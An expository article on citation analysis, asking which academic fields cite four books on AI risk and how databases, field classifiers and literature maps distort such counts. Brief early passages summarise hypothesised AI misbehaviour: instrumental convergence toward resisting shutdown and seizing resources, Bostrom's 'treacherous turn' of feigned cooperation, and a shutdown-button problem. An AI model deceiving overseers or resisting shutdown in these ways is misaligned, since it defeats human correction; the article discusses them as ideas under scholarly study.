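# Which academic disciplines cite Superintelligence, Human Compatible, The Precipice and The Alignment Problem

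## The four books and how scholars' citations are counted

*Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* are about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and *The Precipice* covers AI among other dangers. The four books appeared between 2014 and 2020 and found readers well outside universities. Their authors are two Oxford philosophers, a Berkeley computer scientist and a writer on technology. All four authors think AI systems could come to act against the wishes of the people who build or use them. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend or value.

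Scholars in many fields cite these books, and whether they do so in philosophy journals, law journals or machine learning conference papers is one clue to who took up the arguments. Nobody seems to have published a count of the four books' citations by discipline, so the evidence has to come less directly from citation databases (indexes of which publications cite which), researchers' maps of whole literatures, and readings of the citing texts.

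### Four kinds of book

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) is a philosophical treatise about an intellect that vastly exceeds human ability in nearly every area. Bostrom was a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes how such an intellect could arise, argues that the default outcome would be catastrophe, and looks for ways to avoid it, as Brundage (2015) outlines in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*.

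The argument depends on two theses that Bostrom had already stated in a journal article, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could have no goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different aims will probably pursue them. If both theses are true, a machine with a harmless-sounding aim still has a reason to resist shutdown and to take resources that people need.

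In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom also warns that an AI could behave cooperatively while it is weak and strike once it is strong enough to win. He calls this the treacherous turn. If it can happen, good behaviour in the laboratory is poor evidence of safety, because a dangerous system would behave well there too.

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) was published by Viking in October 2019. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote the leading textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. He criticises the usual way of building AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. People seldom manage to write the objective down completely, and a capable machine will pursue the faulty version. Russell proposes instead that the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it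 should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, whereas an uncertain machine has a reason to allow the shutdown, because the attempt is evidence that it has misread what people want.

In his Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, the blogger Scott Alexander called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book" and Russell's a "bizarrely normal, respectable" one. He also thought Russell was defending a much weaker claim, that if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become smarter than people, and maybe people should worry about this. A scholar who cites Russell may therefore be endorsing much less than one who cites Bostrom.

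*The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, covers existential risks of every kind, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bloomsbury published it in London and Hachette in the United States, both in 2020. A table in the book gives Ord's personal estimates for the next hundred years. He puts the total risk at one in six, most of it from unaligned AI, at one in ten. He gives nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each, and an asteroid strike one in a million. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that margin surprisingly narrow, and could not tell exactly which kinds of AI failure the one in ten covers.

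Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), published by W. W. Norton in October 2020, is a work of journalism about the people who build machine learning systems and what goes wrong with them. Christian told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that the work took four years and about a hundred interviews with machine learning researchers. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah lists cases from the book, including the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and a neural network that treated asthma as protecting patients from pneumonia. Christian treats these failures and the longer-term fear of losing control of AI as parts of one problem.

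These differences affect what a citation count can mean. A climate researcher can cite Ord without holding any view on AI, and a legal scholar can cite Christian for the story of a bail algorithm. Scholars can also cite other publications for the same ideas, which doesn't add to the books' counts. Someone discussing the orthogonality thesis can cite Bostrom's 2012 article, and a machine learning researcher who builds on Russell's proposal can cite the conference papers in which Russell's group worked out the mathematics.

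### How a citation reaches a database

Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index in 1963 from 613 journals. It grew into Web of Science, the standard commercial index until Scopus and Google Scholar arrived in 2004. OpenAlex, a free nonprofit database, followed in 2022. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, explain where its records come from. A publisher sends an article's details, including its reference list, to Crossref, the agency that registers permanent identifiers for academic publications. OpenAlex takes the record from Crossref and matches the references to works it already holds. Each match to a book adds one to that book's count. OpenAlex drops a reference to a work it does not hold, whereas Web of Science and Scopus keep an entry for it. Google Scholar indexes the full text of documents on the web, which gives it much wider coverage but less control over quality.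 All of these databases make errors, and their counts also depend on what authors put in their reference lists.

A citing work is a publication whose reference list contains the book, so even a review of the book may not count. Brundage's four-page review of *Superintelligence* in an academic journal is excluded because it gives the book's details under the title and not among its dozen references.

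Debate outside journals is even easier to miss. Brundage names three sceptics of Bostrom's idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level: the economist Robin Hanson, the researcher Katja Grace and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning. Hanson and Grace had made their points in blog posts. Bengio's reply appeared in *Popular Science* within a year of the book's publication, but a count of journal citations would not include it.

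### How a citation gets a discipline

Counting by discipline also requires assigning each citing work to a field. For Web of Science, people assign each journal to one or more subject categories, and every article inherits its journal's categories. But a journal can cover more than one field. *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) describes sorting 19,238 journals into three broad domains, with a person making the final decision on each journal. Even with categories that broad, 1,908 journals ended up in more than one.

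OpenAlex classifies each paper individually. *When AI Classifies* (Cheng and Schintler, 2026) describes how an algorithm clusters publications by their citation links and a language model then names each cluster, or topic, from the titles and abstracts of its hundred most representative papers. There are 4,516 topics. According to *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024), a classifier gives each paper up to three topics, and each topic belongs to one wider field.

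This makes the choice of wider field very important, and some of the choices are odd. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) lists the topics in OpenAlex's artificial intelligence subfield, which include "Law, AI, and Intellectual Property" and "AI in Service Interactions". A law professor who cites Russell in a paper about who owns an AI system's output can therefore be counted as an AI researcher. This makes it harder to tell whether lawyers or engineers read Russell, and tends to exaggerate the technical share.

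The third option is to go by the citing author's department. Of the three, this best shows which community took up an argument, but it takes the most work. OpenAlex has separate records for institutions but not for departments, so the investigator has to read authors' addresses or look people up.

Brundage's review is again a useful example, although a database would not count it as citing the book. The review is four pages long and covers a philosopher's book, but it could be assigned to three disciplines other than philosophy, depending on whether it is classified by journal, topic or author. Its first page shows that it appeared in *Futures*, which a journal scheme would probably place in the social sciences. The keywords listed there are existential risk, artificial intelligence, superintelligence and responsible innovation, which a topic classifier could easily label as AI. The address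 given for Brundage is the Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes at Arizona State University, which makes the author a science policy scholar.

Better data would not remove the disagreement, because some methods classify a text by where it appeared, others by what it is about, and others by who wrote it. Cheng and Schintler compared the literature that Web of Science and OpenAlex each file under public administration. The overlap was limited, and neither collection was just a larger version of the other. Books get strange labels as well. Dominican University's online repository lists the discipline of *Superintelligence* as History.

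### Links between papers

Researchers who map a whole literature usually study links between publications or people as well as citation counts. Bibliographic coupling treats two publications as similar when their reference lists overlap. Co-citation treats two works as related when later publications cite them together. Co-authorship links people who have written something together.

Three real texts show the difference: Bostrom's 2012 article, Brundage's review, and a history of the field by Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. To keep the arithmetic small, this example covers only two works that they might cite, *Superintelligence* and Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work on the "drives" that advanced AI systems would develop. Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence from Omohundro's work. A 1 means that the text lists the work.

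| Citing text | Omohundro (2008) | *Superintelligence* (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2012 article | 1 | 0 |
| Brundage | 1 | 0 |
| Burden et al. | 1 | 1 |

Coupling is calculated by multiplying the entries in two texts' rows column by column and adding the results. For Bostrom and Brundage, this gives (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1, meaning they share one reference. Every other pair of texts in the table also scores 1. Co-citation uses the same calculation on two columns. The result here is (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, because only Burden et al. cite both works. If Brundage had included the book in the reference list, the co-citation score would be 2, and so would the coupling score for Brundage and Burden et al.

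A coupling map shows the citing papers, and the link between two papers is fixed once both are published, whereas a co-citation map shows the cited works and changes as new papers come out. Co-citation is therefore the better guide to which works scholars associate with a book like *Superintelligence*. Co-authorship links don't depend on reference lists. Judging by these three texts alone, Burden would have links to several colleagues, while Bostrom and Brundage, who each wrote alone, would have none.

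### Four uses of a citation

Every 1 in the table counts the same, whether the citing text mentions a scholar in passing or builds on their work. Brundage names Omohundro once, in parentheses, as an example of the conference papers that came before Bostrom's book. Bostrom calls Omohundro's two papers pioneering, adopts the underlying idea and explains why the word "drive" is misleading. One has to read the citing text to see how a citation is used.

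Brundage's parenthesis is a passing mention, meaning it names a work as background without using, testing or answering its argument. It could be deleted without changing the rest of the review.

A citation can also supply a premise that the author needs to reach a further conclusion. Ord's treatment of AI is an example. Ord later wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that *The Precipice* had focused on the "classical threat scenario" of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. If that scenario is implausible, Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI loses much of its support. A policy paper that quotes the estimate therefore relies indirectly on Bostrom, even if it doesn't cite him.

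Other authors treat an argument as a research problem to formalise or solve. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues on an AI with a shutdown button, whose designers try to correct its behaviour by choosing how much it values being shut down. If the value is too low, the AI resists shutdown. If it is too high, the AI provokes its overseers into pressing the button. If the designers balance the two so that the AI is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks. Here instrumental convergence, a philosopher's thesis, has become a technical problem. One would hope to find this kind of use in machine learning papers if that field had adopted the argument.

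Finally, scholars can criticise an argument. Ben Garfinkel, whose objection Burden et al. also report, compares instrumental convergence to a bad argument about aeroplanes. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave some of them open, but nobody should expect to board such a plane, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Likewise, people will not necessarily build an AI system that seeks power just because most possible systems would.

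Uptake means using an argument as a premise, as a research problem or as a target of sustained criticism, so Garfinkel's objection counts but a friendly passing mention does not. Many texts will not fit under one heading, so the unit to classify is the passage rather than the paper. In the same four pages, for example, Brundage accepts as premises Bostrom's two theses and the need for care that follows from them, and criticises the chapters on society for offering few concrete proposals.

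## What citation databases record for each book, and where they go wrong

Academic Influence, a site that ranks scholars, lists 611 citations for *Superintelligence* in its profile *Nick Bostrom*, but doesn't name the database behind each count. PhilArchive, an open archive that displays citation counts from PhilPapers, the main index of philosophy, lists 308. Paperguide, a search site for research papers, also lists 308 citations for Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, again without naming a database. The match between the two figures seems to be a coincidence.

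| Book | Citations | Source | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | 611 | Academic Influence | 2022 or later |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | 308 | PhilArchive | Late 2024 or 2025 |
| *Human Compatible* (2019) | | | |
| *The Precipice* (2020) | At least 49 | PhilArchive | Late 2024 or later |
| *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | 308 | Paperguide | |

The table has no totals from Google Scholar, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar or Scopus, the databases that cover every field, and no total of any kind for *Human Compatible*, so it can't show which of the four books scholars cite most.

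PhilArchive lists 50 works that cite *The Precipice*. This figure is a minimum, because such a round number may just be the most that one page displays. "Tough enough?", a paper by Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, appears twice, as a manuscript and as a journal article, so the list contains 49 different works. Thorstad wrote or co-wrote six of them, so the number of independent readers is rather lower. Judging by titles and abstracts, only six of the 49 are mainly about AI, autonomous machines or digital minds. Others are about nuclear energy, genetic enhancement, Covid-19 or whether to spread life to other solar systems.

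Older books have had longer to collect citations, so citations per year are a fairer comparison. PhilArchive's figure for *Superintelligence* dates from ten or eleven years after publication, so the book averaged 28 to 31 citations a year. The 49 works citing *The Precipice* average about ten a year, but this is again a minimum, and the true rate could be as high as that of *Superintelligence*.

Christian's book is harder to rank because its citation rate depends on when Paperguide took its figure. The book was getting about 100 citations a year if that was three years after publication, and about 50 if it was six. Academic Influence's total for *Superintelligence* works out at 76 a year if it dates from 2022 and 51 if it dates from 2026. Christian's book could therefore be getting twice as many citations a year as Bostrom's, or a third fewer.

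### Half the citations from philosophy?

None of these sources divides a book's citations by field, and no such breakdown seems to exist elsewhere for any of the four. PhilArchive's count of 308 is not a reliable measure of citations from philosophers, so dividing it by 611 does not establish that about half of the works citing *Superintelligence* are philosophical.

The two readings have different dates, though, and PhilPapers doesn't index only philosophers. Its list for *The Precipice* includes an article from a Spanish public health journal. Doing the same division for other works by Bostrom also reveals a more interesting problem.

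| Work | PhilArchive | Academic Influence | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 308 | 611 | 50% |
| "The Superintelligent Will" | 44 | 153 | 29% |
| "A history of transhumanist thought" | 116 | 447 | 26% |
| "Existential risks" | 80 | 351 | 23% |
| Survey of expert opinion on AI, with Vincent Müller | 39 | 408 | 10% |

The book's share is far higher than any of the papers'. Perhaps philosophers make up more of the book's audience, while people in other fields prefer to cite the survey for its forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. But the same pattern would appear if Academic Influence's data missed many citations of books. PhilArchive also records a second version of both the survey and "Existential risks", and those versions may have separate citations. We can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right, so the 50% can't be used as an estimate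 of philosophy's share.

### Wrong dates, wrong authors and wrong fields

PhilArchive dates *Superintelligence* to 2003, eleven years too early, and lists Bostrom as its editor rather than its author. An abstract by Thorstad in the same index correctly refers to "Bostrom 2014". Dividing the book's 308 citations by the years since 2003 gives about 14 a year, half the real rate. The wrong date might also mean that the index has merged the book with an older work, in which case some of the citations belong to that work.

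Academic Influence has different problems. It splits "The Superintelligent Will" into two records, one with 140 citations and one with 13, so the first record alone omits 8% of the total. (The table above adds them together.) It also wrongly credits Bostrom with a paper on the damage done by fracture fluid, which has 44 citations, and another on identifying signals with neural networks. It even credits him with *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, which is Brundage's review of *Superintelligence*.

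Errors in sorting by field are more systematic. Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a profile built on OpenAlex data, lists Bostrom's fields as astronomy and astrophysics, cognitive neuroscience, and sociology and political science. It places 22 of Bostrom's 47 papers in astronomy and also assigns 22 papers to a topic called "Space Science and Extraterrestrial Life", so this one label probably accounts for the whole astronomy total. Bostrom has written about cosmology, in papers such as "Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis", but 22 papers is a lot, so the topic probably also includes philosophical work on human extinction and on what people can infer from their own existence.

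The neuroscience papers have a similar explanation. The profile counts 15 papers under cognitive neuroscience, and 13 papers have the topic "Neuroethics, Human Enhancement, Biomedical Innovations". A paper on whether it is right to improve people's memories with drugs is ethics, but a count by field would record it as brain science. If OpenAlex's scheme misclassifies Bostrom's papers this way, it can also misclassify papers by philosophers who cite him.

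Rankless' *Toby Ord* lists 18 papers with only 380 citations in total, so the figure is not a count for *The Precipice*. It places four of the papers in artificial intelligence, under the topic "Computability, Logic, AI Algorithms". These are probably Ord's papers on the theory of computation, which have little to do with the AI risks discussed in the book.

The Rankless figure for Ord also differs from OpenAlex's own total, because Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. This rule excludes a lot of recent work. Of the 49 works on PhilArchive's list for *The Precipice*, 24 have no citations recorded there. OpenAlex would have found citations for some of these, but a book from 2020 will still lose more under this rule than a paper from 2005.

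Both Rankless profiles list topics for the papers that cite the author, but these lists are identical to the ones for the author's own papers. For Bostrom, both lists give extraterrestrial life (22 papers), neuroethics (13) and philosophy and theoretical science (4). The site seems to have reused the author's own topics to describe the citing papers, so the lists don't show which fields cite Bostrom or Ord.

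### Why databases handle books badly

Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets a computer match a reference to the right record. References to a trade book usually have none, so the database has to compare the author, title and year instead. A small difference in any of these can produce a second record for the same book, or no match, in which case OpenAlex drops the reference.

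Book reviews add to the confusion, because a review in a journal does have a DOI and often uses the book's title as its own. *Minds and Machines* published a review of *Superintelligence* whose heading gives Nick Bostrom's name, then the book's full title, publisher, page count and price. McNicoll's (2021) review in *Population and Development Review* is similarly titled *Toby Ord The Precipice*. Software that looks for the closest match to a reference could easily pick the review and credit the citation to the reviewer.

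Paperguide's record for Christian's *The Alignment Problem* has a similar error. It gives the book's title and author, but the abstract is a complete review by Emily Wenger, then a graduate student in computer science at the University of Chicago. The record is dated 2021, a year after the book came out. Few of the 308 citations can have been meant for a short review, but the record doesn't show whether any were.

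Differences between editions also split a book's records. The Social Science Research Council's online library dates Bostrom's book to 2016, presumably from the paperback. Vaski, a Finnish library network, dates Ord's to 2021. BibBase, which hosts researchers' bibliographies, has a 2021 entry for Christian's book, titled *ALIGNMENT PROBLEM*, with a different ISBN from the hardcover's. Texas A&M University's library catalogue gives the publisher of Russell's book as "Pinguin".

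These errors matter because the Finnish and Texan catalogues both generate references for readers to copy. Both include a warning to check these references, but an author who doesn't will copy the wrong year or publisher into a reference list, and from there it reaches the citation databases.

Translations are harder still, because even the title changes. Academic Influence has a separate record, with no citations, for the Spanish version of Bostrom's history of transhumanist thought. The German edition of *Superintelligence* is called *Superintelligenz* and has a completely different subtitle, so a program that compares titles may not recognise it as the same book. Machine learning researchers publish mostly in English, while lawyers and philosophers often write in their own languages and cite translations. When a database doesn't merge translations with the original, it therefore probably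 understates the humanities' share of a book's citations.

A search for *The Alignment Problem*, the main title of Christian's book, also finds *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a 2022 paper by the AI researchers Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. The paper is about how deep learning systems might come to pursue harmful goals, and many of its readers are machine learning researchers. If a database confused the two works, these researchers' citations of the paper would make Christian's book look more popular in technical research than it is.

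Searching the full text of papers doesn't help, because "the alignment problem" is also the ordinary name for the problem. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for example, uses the phrase in the abstract of a 2023 article in *Synthese* to describe its topic. To find citations of Christian's book, someone has to search for his name and the subtitle, *Machine Learning and Human Values*, and then check the reference lists. Searching for Ord's title takes some care too, since Bostrom co-wrote a paper called "Racing to the precipice".

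### Allowing for the size of each field

Even a perfect count of citations by field would be hard to interpret, because some fields publish far more than others. The over-representation ratio corrects for this by dividing a field's share of a book's citations by that field's share of all indexed publications. A ratio of 1 means the field cites the book as often as expected for its size.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A book has 200 citing works, 50 from philosophy and 50 from computer science. Philosophy makes up 1% of all publications in the database, and computer science 10%.

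| Field | Citing works | Share of citations | Share of all publications | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 50 | 25% | 1% | 25 |
| Computer science | 50 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| All other fields | 100 | 50% | 89% | 0.56 |

Suppose the database holds a million publications, including 10,000 in philosophy and 100,000 in computer science. If one in 200 philosophy publications and one in 2,000 computer science publications cite the book, each field has produced 50 citing works. But a philosophy publication picked at random is ten times as likely to cite the book as a computer science one.

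The raw count shows where the citing literature is. Someone who wanted to read everything written in response to this book would have as much to read in computer science as in philosophy. The ratio measures how common it is for people in a field to cite the book, so it is the better guide to whether a discipline as a whole took notice of an argument. But fifty computer scientists working seriously on a problem can achieve a great deal even if the rest of their field has never heard of it, and the ratio would understate their importance.

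Gaps in a database also distort the ratio less than the count. Suppose the database in the example had missed half of all philosophy publications, at random. The count for philosophy would fall from 50 to 25, and computer science would seem to have cited the book twice as often as philosophy. The two ratios would rise slightly, to about 28 and 2.8, but philosophy's would still be ten times as high.

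The ratios are less reliable when papers are assigned to the wrong field. If a classifier moved ten of the philosophy papers to computer science, philosophy's ratio would drop from 25 to 20, while computer science's would rise only from 2.5 to 3. Small fields are always more sensitive to such errors, and philosophy is the smaller field here. Bostrom's profile suggests that ten misplaced papers out of fifty would not be surprising.

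Both shares also have to come from the same database and the same years. Dividing PhilArchive's count for *Superintelligence* by philosophy's share of OpenAlex would give a meaningless number, since PhilPapers selects works for their relevance to philosophy.

### Who saves Bostrom's article

There is one real breakdown by discipline for Bostrom's article "The Superintelligent Will", which is closely related to Superintelligence, but it covers readers, not citations. The readers are users of Mendeley, a program for storing papers to read or cite. Altmetric, a company that tracks attention to research, reports that 239 Mendeley users had saved the article as of about March 2024.

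Of these readers, 45 (19%) were in computer science and 38 (16%) in philosophy. Another 18 were in business and management, 16 in the social sciences and 14 in engineering. Other fields made up 64, and the remaining 44 had no recorded discipline.

Computer scientists are the largest named group, which counts a little against the idea that only philosophers were interested in Bostrom's two theses. But their lead is only seven people, and the 44 readers of unknown discipline could reverse it. Computer science is also a much larger field, so philosophers are probably more over-represented, but calculating a ratio would require the disciplines of all Mendeley users.

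The figures are weak evidence about who cites *Superintelligence*. Saving a paper takes one click, and many people never read what they save. Half of the 239 were students, including 39 working towards a bachelor's degree, and most bachelor's students will never publish anything a citation database could count. Only 26 described themselves as researchers. The article also differs from the book. It is 15 pages long, appeared in a journal that covers both philosophy and AI, and contains the two theses but not the book's chapters on strategy and policy. A political scientist interested in how states might race to build AI would have good reason to cite the book but little reason to cite the article.

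## Maps of the existential risk and AI ethics literatures

Citation databases don't break down the four books' citations by field, but researchers have used them to map the literatures on existential risk and AI ethics, where the books should appear. Some of these maps rank the most cited works or authors. Bostrom ranks high in both literatures, and Ord ranks high in the one on existential risk. Russell ranks high in one study of AI ethics, perhaps mostly because of a textbook, and none of the studies singles out Christian's book.

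### Ten clusters of existential risk research

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) mapped the existential risk literature in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex for documents containing the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Global catastrophic risk also covers disasters that would kill a large share of humanity without ending it. The search returned 3,437 documents, which the team grouped by the similarity of their reference lists (bibliographic coupling). They kept 1,105 of these in ten clusters.

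Two thirds of the documents dropped out. About half of the original set had no connection to the main group, mostly because their references barely overlapped with it, but sometimes because their reference lists in OpenAlex were wrong or missing. Others used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as a danger to one person or one industry. The researchers read titles and abstracts and removed a cluster when most of them thought it was irrelevant, so the map depends on their judgement as well as on citations.

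| Cluster | What its documents discuss |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions of existential risk, ways to estimate it, duties to future people |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control, social effects of AI, the moral status of machines |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, solar geoengineering |
| Governance | Global institutions, innovation, geoengineering |
| Pandemics | Preparedness, Covid-19, how people perceive risk |
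| Transhumanism | Making people more moral or longer-lived through technology |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a nuclear war or a huge eruption |
| Risk management and mitigation | Linked crises, supply chains, infrastructure |
| Reasoning and risk | Cognitive biases, unforeseeable events, technological risks |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology and its possible misuse |

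The clusters group papers by topic rather than discipline, so papers by a lawyer and a computer scientist can easily land in the same cluster if they cite the same works on AI risk. The artificial intelligence cluster is the largest, with climate change close behind. AI researchers did not necessarily write most of the papers in the AI cluster, which includes articles from the *American Review of Public Administration* on AI in bureaucracies, the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* on whether AI systems could be legal persons, and a journal of theology and science. It also includes a long preprint by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on technical research that could reduce the risk of extinction.

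The two largest overlaps between clusters are between Foundations and climate change and between Foundations and artificial intelligence. Jehn and colleagues think the overlap with artificial intelligence arose because many early scholars of existential risk were particularly interested in AI and cited work on it in their general writings. That seems likely, but cluster size probably also contributes. The overlap between two clusters is a sum over all their documents, so artificial intelligence and climate change, the two biggest clusters, would tend to have large overlaps anyway.

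The method gives *Superintelligence* very little weight in linking the first two clusters, although people in both have reason to cite it. Jehn and colleagues used fractional counting, which divides the link from a shared reference by the number of times the whole dataset cites that reference. For example, if 200 documents cited *Superintelligence*, any two of them would get a link of 1/200 from sharing it. An obscure report cited only by those two would add 1/2, a hundred times as much. This stops famous works from merging all the documents into one cluster, but it also means that the clusters reveal little about who shares an interest in a famous book.

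The literature grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in the Foundations cluster, and authorship is even more concentrated in the food security cluster. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger are the most prolific authors overall. Many of the others work at a few specialised institutes, which included Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed. A work can therefore collect many citations in those two clusters from only a few people. The artificial intelligence cluster has a wider range of authors, so citations there are better evidence of independent interest.

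Journals divide in a similar way. *Futures* and *AI & Society*, neither of which is a technical machine learning venue, are the most common outlets overall. Jehn and colleagues write that *Futures* appears only in the Foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on artificial intelligence and on reasoning and risk. This can't be literally true, because their own reference list includes *Futures* articles that they place in the clusters on artificial intelligence, climate change, governance and food security. They probably mean that each journal is among the leading outlets only in those clusters they name for it.

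### Where Bostrom's and Ord's books appear

Jehn and colleagues find three works most prominent by citation count and OpenAlex's relevance score: Bostrom's 2002 paper introducing the term "existential risk", Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and *The Precipice*. They add that *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of the three. They give no figures and discuss neither *Human Compatible* nor *The Alignment Problem*.

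The comparison seems to have come from a reviewer. In the open review of the preprint, also called *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, an anonymous reviewer asked in March 2025 which works had been most influential, and suggested *The Precipice* and *Superintelligence* among the candidates. The reviewer thought that how influential a text is matters more than how many texts someone has published.

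*Superintelligence*'s lead is weaker evidence about existential risk research than it may seem. OpenAlex's usual citation count includes every citing work it has matched, not just those in a particular sample. If Jehn and colleagues used that count, the book's total includes any citations from machine learning papers, management journals and other sources. The finding would then show that scholars in general cite *Superintelligence* more than *The Precipice*, which PhilArchive's incomplete counts could not establish, but it would not show which scholars do so.

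*The Precipice* falls in the food security cluster, among papers on getting food from leaves and protein from microbes. Jehn and colleagues suggest that the book and the cluster share an interdisciplinary outlook. A simpler explanation is that coupling places a book by the works it cites. Ord discusses nuclear war and volcanic eruptions, two of the disasters that food researchers plan for, so he and they probably cite some of the same sources. The book's placement therefore doesn't show that food researchers read it.

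In the final version, Jehn and colleagues report that the clusters' shares of the literature have stayed fairly similar since about 2010, with AI now accounting for roughly a quarter of each year's publications. Any jump after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 was too small for them to mention. They do agree with the reviewer that attention to AI has intensified over time. The reviewer pointed out that Bostrom's 2002 paper had only a paragraph on AI and the 2008 volume only one chapter.

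### What a search for a phrase leaves out

The sample included only documents that used one of the two phrases, whether or not they cited Bostrom. A conference paper on training software agents not to resist being switched off might cite *Superintelligence* for the claim that capable agents would resist, but call its subject "safe interruption". The search would miss that paper unless it also contained the phrase "existential risk". It would find an essay that called AI an existential risk in its abstract, even if the essay never mentioned Bostrom.

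The sample is therefore biased towards people who write about the general idea. Jehn and colleagues admit this, and one of their examples is Jehn's own paper on seaweed as food after a nuclear war. Concern about global catastrophes inspires this kind of work, but the paper doesn't use either phrase, so the search did not return it. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers who write detailed studies often see no need to refer back to the big ideas. If machine learning researchers behave the same way, the map will miss much of their work even where they accept Bostrom's argument.

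The search can miss even papers that use the phrase. OpenAlex searches titles and abstracts, but it can search the full text only when it has it, so a paper that mentions existential risk once in the body may not turn up. The search can also leave out a lot of relevant research. Scientists have studied nuclear war for decades, for example, but it has no cluster of its own because most of that research predates the terminology and belongs to a separate literature.

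A further problem is that much technical AI research never reaches a journal. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kirchner and others, who gathered alignment research from various sources and found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic channels. Much of the rest was on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum.

Shackelford et al. (2020) instead built a bibliography of the same literature by crowdsourcing. Researchers marked publications as relevant to existential risk or not, and a machine learning model used those decisions to help find more. A person can recognise a relevant paper that uses neither of Jehn's phrases, so this approach could in principle include the switch-off paper. But the result depends on who marks the publications, and researchers who think of existential risk as a subject for philosophy and policy might reject a paper full of experiments.

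Jehn and colleagues compared the two collections and found the same overall growth in the number of publications, which suggests that their search phrases don't fully explain the growth. They also note that the prominent works on their list appear in Shackelford's bibliography. The comparison doesn't cover disciplines, so it can't show whether human judgement would have included more computer scientists.

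### AI safety in a classification from 2017

An older map does assign papers to disciplines. KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, sorted the papers that Web of Science had indexed by early 2017 into many thousands of small classes. Only two papers in the database had "AI safety" as a keyword, and both are in a class of 283 papers about machine ethics, the question of whether and how machines could make moral decisions. The class also contains *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Roman Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala, which KTH ranks as the most central article in the class. Research on catastrophic AI was apparently too small a field in 2017 to have its own class.

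Web of Science files 80 of the 283 papers under philosophy and 62 under artificial intelligence. Because philosophy is a much smaller field, its count is much further from what chance would produce. KTH's chi-square scores, which measure that distance, are 9,119 for philosophy and 1,939 for artificial intelligence.

The chi-square scores can be converted into ratios of actual to expected papers. The class has 80 philosophy papers. If E is the number expected in a random sample of 283 papers from the whole database, the score is approximately (80 − E)² / E. For a score of 9,119, E must be about 0.69, so a random sample would usually contain one philosophy paper or none, and the class has 116 times as many as expected. The same calculation for artificial intelligence gives an expected number of about 1.9 and a ratio of 33.

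| Web of Science category | Papers in the class | Chi-square | Expected by chance | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 80 | 9,119 | 0.69 | 116 |
| Artificial intelligence | 62 | 1,939 | 1.9 | 33 |
| Ethics | 47 | 6,982 | 0.31 | 151 |
| Information and library science | 35 | 1,692 | 0.70 | 50 |
| International relations | 8 | 110 | 0.51 | 16 |

The last column gives the same over-representation ratio, calculated for the papers in a class instead of the works citing a book. Philosophy has only 29% more papers than artificial intelligence, but its ratio is three and a half times as high. Ethics has fewer papers than artificial intelligence but the highest ratio. AI researchers did not ignore the subject, though. All five fields have ratios well above 1, and artificial intelligence papers were 33 times as common in this class as in the whole database.

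Even that number probably overstates the technical side. Sixteen of the papers come from *Minds and Machines*, the journal that published Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will". Web of Science now files this journal under artificial intelligence, although much of what it publishes is philosophy. If it did the same in 2017, only 46 of the 62 artificial intelligence papers came from elsewhere. The fields also overlap. *Ethics and Information Technology*, which supplied 25 papers, is now classed under philosophy, ethics and information science, so one article in it can be counted in three rows of the table.

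KTH also arranged its classes in a hierarchy. The machine ethics class belongs to a group on information privacy, which is part of a larger group on information science. That larger group belongs to a group of 3.9 million papers in economics, education and psychology, so someone looking for AI safety among the computer science papers would not have found the machine ethics class.

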